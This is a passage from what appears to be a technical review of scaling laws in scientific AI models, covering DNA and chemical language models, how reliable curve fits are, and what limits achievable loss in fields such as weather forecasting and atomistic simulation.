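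The largest recent effort to collect new sequences comes from Basecamp Research, a company that gathers DNA from environments around the world. In *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models*, Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues (2026) trained DNA models on the company's database, BaseData, which held more than 10 billion new genes from over a million newly discovered species. The largest model has 28 billion parameters and processed 9.7 trillion DNA letters.

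Basecamp Research's *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* (2026) compares models trained on BaseData with models trained on the metagenomic part of OpenGenome2, the public collection used for Evo 2. The models had 100 million, 1 billion or 7 billion parameters, and each was trained on 350 billion letters from one of the two sources. The smallest model did better with the public data and the largest did better with BaseData. The exponent relating perplexity to model size was 0.058 for BaseData and 0.047 for OpenGenome2, so a tenfold larger model lowers perplexity by 12.5 percent with BaseData and 10.3 percent with OpenGenome2.

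This is rare evidence that the source of the data can change the slope of a scaling law as well as its height. The evidence is limited, since each exponent is based on only three models. If the researchers tested each model on its own kind of data, the steeper curve may only mean that BaseData contains more patterns for a large model to find, not that training on it makes the model better at predicting DNA from other datasets.

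The result also doesn't show that new species caused the difference. Munsamy and colleagues themselves offer sequence length as an explanation. Metagenomic sequencing recovers genomes in pieces, which average about 18,000 letters in BaseData but 4,000 in the public set. The models process 8,192 letters at a time, so a BaseData input usually contains several neighboring genes. A large model can learn from that context, while a small one is still learning simpler patterns. Retraining on BaseData cut into 4,000-letter pieces would show how much of the gain remains. If the steeper slope disappeared, that would mean it came from more complete sequences rather than from the number of species.

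The tests of usefulness also change several things at once. Munsamy and colleagues adapted EDEN to design recombinases, enzymes that insert DNA at a chosen site, and report that success in computer checks rose strongly with scale. But the larger versions also learned from more example sites: 3,300 for the 1-billion-parameter version, 340,000 for the 7-billion and 4 million for the 28-billion. The adapted model also came close to the matching natural enzyme more often when that enzyme's family was common in the training data. It did so in 34 percent of attempts for one of the most common families, compared with 5.9 percent overall. Close relatives were evidently useful here, even in a database built for variety.

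### More, more varied or cleaner?

The evidence is strongest for a gain from adding distinct sequences. A large model improves when it trains on new proteins instead of passing through UniRef50 a dozen times. The 85-million-parameter comparison suggests that ordinary UniRef90 proteins would have helped about as much as metagenomic ones. This benefit should shrink once a dataset is large enough to need only a few passes, because a few repeats are nearly as good as new data.

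Variety has a narrower effect in these studies. The Dayhoff models provide the best evidence because they were all the same size. Adding new sources improved their predictions for proteins like those in the sources but worsened predictions for others. A larger model might predict both well. The effect of cleaner data is the hardest to judge because none of these studies changed quality while keeping the number and variety of sequences the same.

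Researchers could run a better test with existing databases. They could draw several training sets from GigaRef with the same number of distinct amino acids, some from many protein families and some from few, and make versions of each with and without fragments. They would then train small and large models on every set for the same number of steps and test them on UniRef and metagenomic proteins. If variety matters most, models trained on the sets drawn from many families should have lower loss on both tests, and the difference should be greater for the larger models.

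## Does lower loss in chemical language models bring better results?

Collecting new protein sequences takes fieldwork, but a computer can list new molecules almost without limit. Public libraries already contain billions of compounds that chemists could make, so a chemical model can train on new data for a long time. It is less clear how much the falling loss helps chemists.

Chemical language models are the scientific models most similar to text models because they process molecules as strings of symbols. In the usual format, SMILES, letters stand for atoms, while punctuation and digits mark double bonds, branches and rings. Ethanol is CCO, and aspirin is CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O. A model trains by predicting the next symbol or a hidden one. Chemists then use it to propose new molecules or predict properties such as solubility and toxicity.

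Frey, Soklaski, Axelrod and colleagues (2023) gave an early report of power laws in *Neural scaling of deep chemical models*. They trained models, some with a billion parameters or more, on up to ten million molecules and found a scaling exponent of 0.17 for the largest dataset. In a later post of the same name for Valence Labs, they added that pretrained models, including their own ChemGPT, had not consistently beaten simpler methods at predicting properties. Three larger studies have since compared loss with usefulness and reached different conclusions.

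### Searching for molecules that score well

Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues ran more than 30,000 experiments on models with 500,000 to one billion parameters in *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, which they posted in August 2025 and have since revised. They trained their main series of models on about 100 million molecules from PubChem, a public database. Each model processed 20 tokens per parameter, where a token is roughly one atom or punctuation mark, so the largest model made about four passes through the data. They measured loss in bits per molecule, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the whole text string representing the molecule.

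The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.69 and the best number of tokens as C^0.31, close to the early result of Kaplan and colleagues for text. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on six model sizes, and the 68 percent interval for the model-size exponent runs from 0.59 to 0.76. The exact split also matters little here, since at the largest budget in the fit, using 20 tokens per parameter instead of the best ratio of about 3 raised the loss by less than 1 percent.

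The researchers used reinforcement learning to turn a trained model into a search tool. The model generates a batch of molecules, a program scores them, and further training makes the best ones more likely. One benchmark has 22 tasks, such as finding molecules that resemble a known drug but have better properties. The program scores up to 10,000 molecules per task. Each task's result ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model finds good molecules early. The other test is docking, in which software estimates how strongly a molecule would bind to a protein. The table gives the sum of the docking scores for five proteins, and a more negative number is better.

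| Parameters | Loss (bits per molecule) | Search score (out of 22) | Docking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 71.5 | – | −63.0 |
| 5 million | 54.1 | 16.45 | −65.8 |
| 32 million | 48.1 | 16.48 | −66.3 |
| 157 million | 46.0 | 16.54 | −66.3 |
| 300 million | 45.5 | 16.64 | −66.1 |
| 1 billion | 45.0 | 16.68 | −66.2 |

Increasing the model's size from 5 million to one billion parameters lowered the loss by 9.1 bits, so the largest model assigns a typical real molecule about 550 times the probability that the 5-million-parameter model does. The search score rose by only 0.23, or 1.4 percent. Chance could explain that increase, because the published variation on individual tasks suggests that the total differs by about 0.2 between repeated runs. A 32-million-parameter model that used longer tokens also scored 16.68. The billion-parameter model took about 40,000 times as much compute to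 train as the 5-million-parameter model.

The lower loss reflects more than memorization, because it also fell on held-out molecules chosen to be as unlike the training data as possible, from 92 to 59 bits over the same range of sizes. Larger models also seem to learn more chemistry. Balaji and colleagues fitted linear formulas that predict a molecule's properties from a model's internal activations. Between the smallest and largest models, the share of variance explained rose from 57 to 78 percent for the search objectives, and from 74 to 94 percent for physical descriptors such as molecular weight. Part of the rise may come from larger models giving the formulas more activations to use. Still, the larger models appear to hold useful information that the search doesn't use.

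### Whether the search hides the difference

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models*, object to using such searches as evidence about scaling, arguing that the score often depends more on the search method than on the pretrained model. They cite TRIO, which combines a language model with a tree search. It can find acceptable molecules in nearly 100 percent of attempts, mainly because the search directly optimizes the quantities used to measure success.

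The set-up of the disputed experiments gives this argument some support. Each search began with the 100 best-scoring molecules from a public collection of 250,000, which did not count toward the limit of 10,000 molecules scored during the search. With good examples to start from and thousands of scores as feedback, a small model may need little more than the ability to write valid and varied strings. Balaji and colleagues largely agree. They say that at these limits the benchmarks mainly measure how efficiently the training exploits the scoring program, and call for stricter ones.

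A stricter limit would also be more realistic, because a laboratory that has to make and measure each compound might be able to test only a hundred. A better starting model could matter much more there. For now, the result applies to searches with a scoring program that takes little compute, for which a 5-million-parameter model seems to be enough. Balaji and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Medina and colleagues, which also used reinforcement learning in its searches and found that the rate of successful molecules stopped improving with model size.

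Generating molecules without a goal is also a poor test. Chemists usually check whether such molecules are valid, distinct from one another and absent from the training data. Xu and colleagues found that a model with one million parameters wrote valid strings 94 percent of the time after a single pass through 100 million tokens, and nearly all of its molecules were distinct and new, so a larger model has almost no room to improve. Changing only how randomly the model picks each token also shifted some of these measures a lot.

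A more demanding measure is the distance between the distribution of generated molecules and that of real ones. On PubChem, this distance rose from 2.8 to 5.1 when Balaji and colleagues increased model size from 5 million to 32 million parameters, even though the loss fell. On two smaller and narrower databases, the distance fell along with the loss. The PubChem result is hard to explain, since the loss and the distance both compare the model with the same kind of data.

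### Predicting properties

Xu and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion from a different kind of task. They trained 300 models with 1 million to 650 million parameters on 100 million to 3 billion tokens, using SMILES and four other string formats. They varied model size and the amount of data independently, mostly with a single pass through the data. They then adapted models with 4 million to 152 million parameters to nine tasks from MoleculeNet, a standard collection of property measurements. In all, they ran more than 10,000 experiments.

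Errors in predicting water solubility and two related physical properties fell steadily as models grew and trained on more data. Predictions of which molecules block the enzyme BACE also generally improved. Results on the toxicity and side-effect tests were less regular. On Tox21, which covers 12 kinds of toxic effect, accuracy in several formats peaked at 16 million parameters and then declined. On ClinTox, which covers drugs that failed clinical trials because of toxicity, larger models scored above 99 out of 100 with two of the formats.

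Xu and colleagues conclude that the scaling seen in pretraining reliably carries over to such tasks, but the toxicity results don't support a claim that strong. Their advice on splitting compute between model size and data is also hard to use, because for the SAFE format the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute in one of their tables and falls in another.

A smaller study, *Empirical Observations on Parameter Scaling in Chemical Language Models* (2026), compared models with 170 million, 380 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Larger models were consistently more accurate at predicting whether a compound activates PXR, a protein that controls how the body breaks down drugs. The effect of size varied on the other tasks.

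### Ranking models by their loss

Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested whether models with lower pretraining loss perform better on downstream tasks. They trained models with 60,000 to 204 million parameters to fill in hidden tokens in SMILES strings, using 0.7 billion to 42.4 billion training tokens. They then tested the models on 36 MoleculeNet tasks, 24 of which involve predicting quantities from quantum chemistry. For each task, they calculated the Spearman correlation between pretraining loss and error, so a negative value means models with lower loss tend to do worse.

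They changed one resource at a time and tested each model in two ways. In fine-tuning, they adjusted the whole model on labeled examples. In a linear probe, they left the model unchanged and fitted a linear formula to its output. The table gives medians calculated from their published correlations.

| What changed | Models compared | Median correlation, fine-tuning | Tasks with a positive correlation, fine-tuning | Median correlation, linear probe |
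|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7 | 0.96 | 36 of 36 | 0.93 |
| Dataset size | 5 | 0.50 | 27 of 36 | 0.60 |
| Length of training | 17 | −0.46 | 10 of 36 | −0.11 |

When the loss fell because the model was larger, results on the tasks almost always improved. For example, the score for identifying molecules that block HIV rose from 79 with about 6 million parameters to 84 with about 207 million, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The main exceptions were in predicting six energies that describe how a molecule absorbs light, where models with 3 to 6 million parameters did best.

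The result for dataset size is much less certain. Sagawa and Kojima trained only one model on each of five datasets, and with five points a correlation of 0.5 can easily arise by chance. They also trained each model for four passes through its data, so the models with more data trained for longer. Most of the benefit came between 0.7 billion and 2.7 billion tokens, and on the smallest datasets the loss was still falling when training ended.

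The negative correlations for longer training come from an extreme case. All 17 checkpoints belong to one run of a model with 4.87 million parameters. The first checkpoint after the start of training came at about 10.6 billion tokens, or 2,200 per parameter, which is more than 100 times the rule of thumb for text. By then the model had probably learned most of what it could, so later checkpoints differed only slightly in loss. The learning rate also stayed constant, which tends to make checkpoints noisy. The experiment is good evidence against choosing a checkpoint of a small, heavily trained model by its loss, but it doesn't show what longer training would do for a larger model.

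Sagawa and Kojima looked for a better predictor of task performance than loss. They tried the curvature of the loss around the trained parameters and the similarity between the parameter changes needed for pretraining and for the task, but neither was reliable. They recommend testing candidate models on a small set of labeled molecules from the task.

### What accounts for the disagreement

Much of the disagreement between these studies disappears when the tasks are separated. In property prediction, larger models usually did better in the experiments of Xu and colleagues and of Sagawa and Kojima, and the linear formulas of Balaji and colleagues also became more accurate with size. The plateau at 5 million parameters appeared in the search for new molecules, a task on which Xu and colleagues did not test scaling.

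The larger models also used more compute in all three studies. Balaji and colleagues gave larger models more data, whereas the other two teams compared larger and smaller models on the same data. None of the teams compared task results at equal compute, where a larger model might lose some of its advantage.

The similarity between training and test molecules also affects the scores. Sagawa and Kojima divided the molecules at random for 33 of the 36 tasks, which can put close relatives of a labeled training molecule into the test set. The method of division can matter more than model size. On a test of predicting which molecules pass from the blood into the brain, Sagawa and Kojima list a score of 90 for ChemBERTa, an older chemical model, while Xu and colleagues quote 64. Different ways of dividing the molecules probably explain most of that gap. In Sagawa and Kojima's experiments, increasing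 model size from about 1 million to 207 million parameters raised the score on this test by only 4 points.

Balaji and colleagues filtered their pretraining data more strictly, removing every molecule that closely resembled any of about 21,000 compounds already known to do well on their tests. This makes it harder for a large model to gain by memorizing known answers, which may be one reason their search results are flatter.

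String format explains less than loss per token suggests. Xu and colleagues compared formats by this measure, but the formats need different numbers of tokens for the same molecule. Balaji and colleagues measured a loss of 0.33 bits per token in SELFIES, a format in which every string is a valid molecule, and 1.02 in SMILES. But a typical molecule takes about 155 tokens in SELFIES and 47 in SMILES, so the loss per molecule is higher in SELFIES, at 50.9 bits against 48.1. Ranking by loss per token can therefore favor the worse predictor. Format also doesn't explain the plateau, which appeared at about 5 million parameters in every format that Balaji and colleagues tested.

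### When a lower loss can fail to help

The improvement may come from learning details that are irrelevant to the task. CCO and OCC are both correct spellings of ethanol, but software converts every molecule in the training data to one standard spelling. A model that divides its probability equally between the two has a loss one bit higher than a model that has learned the standard spelling, even if both assign ethanol the same total probability. Large molecules have many more possible spellings. Nobody has measured how much of the 9.1-bit improvement comes from learning which spelling is standard.

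Learning which molecules are common in a database may not help much either. Balaji and colleagues point out that natural selection has left traces of function in proteins and DNA, while people assemble chemical libraries for wide coverage and ease of manufacture. Even for proteins, a very accurate model of natural sequences can predict the effects of mutations poorly. Chemical models start with a weaker signal, because a compound's presence in a library is little evidence of whether it would treat a disease.

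Some tasks may also need only what models learn early in pretraining. Balaji and colleagues tracked how quickly a 32-million-parameter model learned to tell valid strings from corrupted ones. The model made 90 percent of its eventual progress after 0.1 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.5 for physical properties. Nearly all of pretraining happens after that point, so it would do little for a search that mainly needs valid strings.

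In other cases, the benchmark limits how much scores can improve. No model can improve much on a ClinTox score of 99. In the search benchmark, a model with 32 million parameters already scored 0.9 or higher on six of the 22 tasks. On two others, every model and every competing method scored below 0.4. Those two tasks require a single molecule that resembles two different ones, so the highest possible score is probably far below 1. Experimental error can also limit scores, because no model can perfectly match inconsistent measurements.

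Finally, the property may depend on facts that the strings don't contain. A SMILES string lists which atoms are bonded, but not the molecule's three-dimensional shapes or the proteins it will meet in the body. In principle a molecule's structure determines how it behaves in a given setting, but working that out takes physics and biology that can't be learned from a list of structures. On Chandar Lab's *NovoMolGen* project page, Balaji and colleagues argue that a molecule's meaning is tied to its chemical function, whereas context shapes the rules for words. This explanation would fit the pattern that Xu and colleagues found, since solubility depends largely on features visible in the string, such as the number of oxygen atoms, while toxicity depends on what the molecule does inside a cell.

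Labeled examples supply some of the missing facts, which may be why larger models help more after fine-tuning than in a search. Another approach is to put measurements into the pretraining data. *Scaling Multi-Modal and Multi-Task Transformers for Small Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that Enchant v2, a model trained on molecular structures, laboratory measurements, protein sequences and written text, follows the usual scaling laws for transformers and that its performance improves predictably. Enchant v2 changed both the data and the training task, so the result can't show which addition mattered, but it suggests that the plateau is not a general limit on chemical models.

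## How far can a fitted curve be extrapolated, and where is its floor?

Researchers fit scaling laws mainly to predict the results of runs before paying for them. The weather law overestimated the performance of its two larger runs, while the single-cell law predicted its held-out runs within half a percent. Both laws fitted their small runs well, so researchers can't judge from a good fit how far to extrapolate the curve.

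### Two curves that look alike

Suppose a laboratory trains a model of fixed size on between 1 million and 10 million distinct cells. The table shows the losses under two laws. The first is a pure power law, 2.00 × D^(−0.03), with D in millions of cells. The second, 1.70 + 0.30 × D^(−0.256), has a floor of 1.70 and a much larger exponent.

| Distinct cells | Loss with no floor | Loss with a floor of 1.70 |
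|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.0000 | 2.0000 |
| 3.16 million | 1.9321 | 1.9235 |
| 10 million | 1.8665 | 1.8665 |
| 100 million | 1.742 | 1.792 |
| 1 billion | 1.626 | 1.751 |

Over the range the laboratory tested, the curves never differ by more than about 0.009, or half a percent. If runs with different random starting values vary by that much, the laboratory can't use its measurements to tell the curves apart. But the curves support very different decisions about adding more cells, because going from a billion cells to a hundred billion would lower the loss by 0.21 under the first law and by at most 0.05 under the second.

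On logarithmic axes, the slope of a curve with a floor is β(1 − E/L), which shrinks as the loss L approaches E. The second curve's slope falls from 0.038 to 0.023 over the tested range, and averages about 0.03. That slight bend is the only sign of the floor. With three runs at equal ratios of D, the floor follows directly from the three losses:

E = (L₁L₃ − L₂²)/(L₁ + L₃ − 2L₂)

A middle loss of 1.9235 gives a floor of 1.70 and an exponent of 0.256, while a middle loss of 1.9321 gives a floor of zero and an exponent of 0.03. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the floor can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size, and in this example it looks less than an eighth. Testing up to a billion cells would make the bend more than five times as large and much easier to see.

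Text studies have covered wider ranges than studies of scientific data. Kaplan and colleagues covered eight powers of ten in compute, while the protein and weather studies each covered three, and the eSEN models for molecules varied in size by a factor of only eight. The difference is smaller for the text fits that people now use, though. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine compute budgets that covered less than three powers of ten, then trained Chinchilla with about 200 times the largest of them.

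### How fragile the fits are

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, mostly for language models. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 shared analysis code, and most did not meaningfully check the law. Most of those that gave the number of data points used fewer than 50. The survey doesn't estimate how many of the laws are wrong, but with so little reported, outsiders can't check most of them.

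Li and colleagues also refitted three sets of language-model runs, changing one choice at a time. For large budgets, the best ratio came out below 18 tokens per parameter when they kept only runs with at most 18, and above 22 when they kept only runs with at least 22. A study can therefore recover the ratio its designers assumed. Dropping the largest models, fixing the learning rate or starting the curve fit from different initial guesses also changed the answer, sometimes by a lot.

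Better curve-fitting software can't remove all of this ambiguity. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) presents a search that finds every version of the two-term law that fits a set of runs almost equally well. On artificial data, two curves had fitting errors within 1 percent of the best possible, but at 300 times the compute of the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75.

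They then fitted four published sets of language-model runs by the usual method, which starts from a grid of initial guesses. Other curves that fitted at least as well disagreed by factors of 14 to 146 when extrapolated the same distance. Part of that spread arose because the method had missed the best fit by 2 to 180 percent. Those sets came from well-funded text research, so a law based on a handful of scientific runs is probably no better determined.

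Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, are more hopeful about small runs. They fitted a law to language models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. The result depended most on how thoroughly they tuned the training settings, such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, they could see no law. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

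Small models need more tuning than large ones because good settings are rarer for them. About 8 percent of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 percent at 134 million. If researchers tune too little, their small models perform worse than they could, and the fitted curve is too steep. Many scientific studies tried only a few settings, and some used the same learning rate for every model size. Tuning small models thoroughly takes fairly little compute, since a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one graphics processor.

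Even with good tuning, the law was reliable only for models up to about ten times larger than those it was fitted to. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on independent samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but their floors varied widely. This affected a choice between two transformer designs. The design that did worse in every test would eventually win if each had its own floor, but would never catch up if they shared one. A shared floor is usually the safer assumption when two networks receive the same inputs and predict the same thing, because the remaining uncertainty then comes from the data.

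The most useful check is to leave the largest runs out of the fit and predict them. The prediction error should be small compared with the improvement between those runs. The jet forecast only partly met this standard. Zhao and Ren also recommend repeating runs with different random seeds and looking for a trend in the fit's errors. If the largest runs all lie above the curve, the slope or floor is probably changing. It would also help if researchers published the whole range of curves that fit their runs, since a single curve doesn't show the uncertainty that matters most to someone buying data or computers.

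### Curves that bend

All of this assumes that the loss follows one power law down to one floor. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, fitted curves made of several power laws joined by smooth bends, which they call breaks. With one break, the formula is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·[1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error, x is the resource and a is the floor. The part of the error above the floor falls with exponent c₀ well before x reaches d, and with exponent c₀ + c₁ well after. A small f makes the change in exponent sudden. If c₁ is negative enough, the error rises past d, which an ordinary power law can't describe.

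This formula gave the best extrapolation on 69 percent of image-classification tasks and 75 percent of language tasks, compared with 14 and 10 percent for the next best formulas. Its advantage was mostly on downstream tasks. For the pretraining loss of language models, an ordinary power law with a floor was nearly as good, and both were typically off by less than 0.2 percent.

With enough breaks, this more flexible formula can fit any smooth curve. But even with one break it has six constants, which a scientific study with five or six runs can't determine.

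A sharp break is also impossible to predict. Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, averaging more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only after including runs with at least 720. Even in a simulation with no noise, they needed runs up to 415 examples. So small scientific runs can't rule out later improvement after a plateau, or a later plateau after steady improvement. Sharma and Kaplan's pancake-shaped data could cause such a plateau.

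### Squared error and cross-entropy

Comparing an exponent for squared error with one for cross-entropy can be very misleading, mostly because the two measures have different floors. Barkeshli and colleagues show that when a learner estimates next-token probabilities by counting, the loss above the floor shrinks as 1/D under both measures. But the floor is zero for squared error against the true probabilities, while for cross-entropy it is the entropy of the data.

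Suppose there are 13 equally likely next tokens, so the entropy is 2.565 nats. If ten times the data cuts the excess cross-entropy from 0.1 to 0.01, the total falls from 2.665 to 2.575. A fit without a floor would give an exponent of 0.015 for the total cross-entropy and 1 for the squared error, even though the learner and the data are the same.

Even after the floor is subtracted, exponents measured with different losses may not be comparable. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) traces the cube-root decline with training time to softmax and cross-entropy, so that decline need not appear under squared error. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) points out that most theories analyze squared error, although language models train on cross-entropy. Exponents of 0.85 for stellar spectra and 0.05 for text therefore don't show that spectra are 17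 times easier to learn. It is fairer to compare models that predict the same data and use the same measure.

### Where the floors come from

A fitted floor is an estimate from a curve, so researchers have to identify its cause to find out whether it is real and whether it can be lowered. Better instruments, labels or inputs would address most of the causes they have measured in science.

Measurement noise is one cause of the floor, and Gowri and colleagues tested how much of it different models can tolerate. Geneformer came within half a bit of its limit with fewer than 1,000 RNA molecules per cell, while scVI needed about 4,000 when predicting the proteins on a cell's surface. For pictures of kidney cells, shrinking the image to about 15 by 15 pixels removed a tenth of the information about cell type. Protein sequences were much more robust, with little loss until about one amino acid in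 1,000 was wrong, an error rate far above that of modern sequencing. Better instruments would therefore help some cell models a great deal but would hardly help protein models.

Labels that come from calculations can also be wrong. The forces on the atoms of an isolated molecule should add up to zero, so a nonzero total reveals a numerical error. In *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?*, Kuryla, Berger and colleagues (2025) found such errors in several popular datasets, and recalculated 1,000 structures from each of four of them with stricter settings. The typical error in a force was 1.7 meV per ångström in SPICE, 4.8 in AIMNet2, 26.9 in Transition1x and 33.2 in part of ANI-1x. The best general-purpose models have errors of around 10 meV per ångström.

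Label errors that large hide improvements in the model. If a model's true error is 10 and the test labels have independent errors of 33.2, the measured error is √(10² + 33.2²), or 34.7. Halving the model's error would lower the measured error only to 33.6. Calculating the labels more carefully lowers this floor. OMol25, the dataset where the force networks' fitted floors were near zero, used stricter settings, and its forces add up to zero. That doesn't fully prove the forces are accurate, because errors on different atoms can cancel.

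Other DFT studies separate the effect of the labels from that of the model. *Application-specific machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2025) describes potentials trained on labels at six levels of precision and tested against both their own labels and the most precise ones. Beyond a certain level, more precise labels stopped helping because the model was too simple. A mismatch in DFT settings between the training and test data can also inflate the measured error. *Democratizing Atomistic Simulation Workflows for the AI Era with the Quantum Accelerator* (2026) reports that matching the settings cut the apparent energy error of models trained on Open Materials 2024 by more than half, with no change to the models.

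Sometimes the input leaves out something that affects the answer. The clearest example is the jet taggers of Vigl and colleagues, whose floor fell by more than half when the model received more facts about each particle. The noise formula of Gowri and colleagues includes a limit of this kind. Suppose a cell's RNA reflects both the age of the embryo and other influences, and age accounts for three quarters of the variation. In their simplest model, even a perfect RNA measurement would give only one bit of information about age. Measuring the other influences would raise that limit. Some missing causes, such as the quantum randomness in how a jet forms, can never become inputs.

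Chaos in the atmosphere is the best candidate for a permanent floor. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that tiny errors in the starting state grow so fast that detailed forecasts lose their skill after about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenges that figure. When the researchers adjusted the starting states of past forecasts, the AI model GraphCast had some skill for at least 33 days. However, they chose the adjustments with hindsight, which forecasters don't have. The same starting states helped another AI model, Pangu-Weather, less, so part of the gain probably came from correcting GraphCast's own mistakes.

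AI models may also be poor tools for locating this limit. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth of very small errors. A model in which errors grow too slowly would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Better observations can still improve forecasts at a given range, but as long as the observations contain any error, chaos will leave a floor on forecast error that rises with the length of the forecast. This floor is probably very low for the six-hour predictions used in training.

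Converting continuous data into tokens discards information. *Precision Tokenization for Multi-Modal Data in High Energy Physics* (2026) measures the share of bits kept as Q·log₂K/(32n), where Q is the number of tokens that replace an item, K is the number of possible tokens, and n is the number of 32-bit values in the item. By this measure, the model of Sharipov and colleagues, which uses eight tokens per cell, keeps about 0.01 percent of the bits. Most of the discarded bits were zeros or noise, so the practical loss was far smaller. But even a model that predicted every token perfectly would score about 0.964 rather than 1 on Sharipov and colleagues' comparison of average gene profiles.

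A larger vocabulary reduces the error from rounding data to the nearest token, but only slowly. According to *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026), the squared error falls as K^(−2/d), where K is the vocabulary size and d is the data's intrinsic dimension. With d = 20, halving the error takes a vocabulary about 1,000 times as large. Designers can avoid the problem by keeping the data continuous. In experiments reported in *Phaedra* (2026), a continuous version of a compression network reconstructed physical fields more accurately than the tokenized version. This kind of floor is easy to miss because the pretraining loss measures only how well a model predicts the tokens, so a coarser vocabulary can lower the loss while discarding more scientific information.

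### Telling the causes of saturation apart

A flat curve can have several causes at once, so one test is seldom enough. These four are practical for most laboratories, and each changes one thing while holding the rest fixed:

- To test for a small model, train larger ones on the same data for the same number of samples, tuning the learning rate for each. If the validation loss falls, the model was too small. If only the training loss falls, the larger models are memorizing.
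- To test for repeated or redundant data, keep the model and the number of training samples fixed, and replace some of the data with items from new sources. If the loss on other unfamiliar sources falls, the old data were too repetitive. Replacing them with more items from the old sources shows whether variety or simply fresh data made the difference.
- To test for a noise floor, make the measurements slightly worse on purpose, for example by discarding a tenth of the detected molecules, and retrain. If performance drops noticeably, better measurements should raise it. For calculated labels, recalculate a few hundred test cases more precisely and score the same model again.
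- To test for a benchmark ceiling, compare the model's score with how well repeated experiments agree with each other. If the two are close, the benchmark has little room left. If the score is much lower and the pretraining loss is still falling, the model is probably learning things that the task doesn't need.
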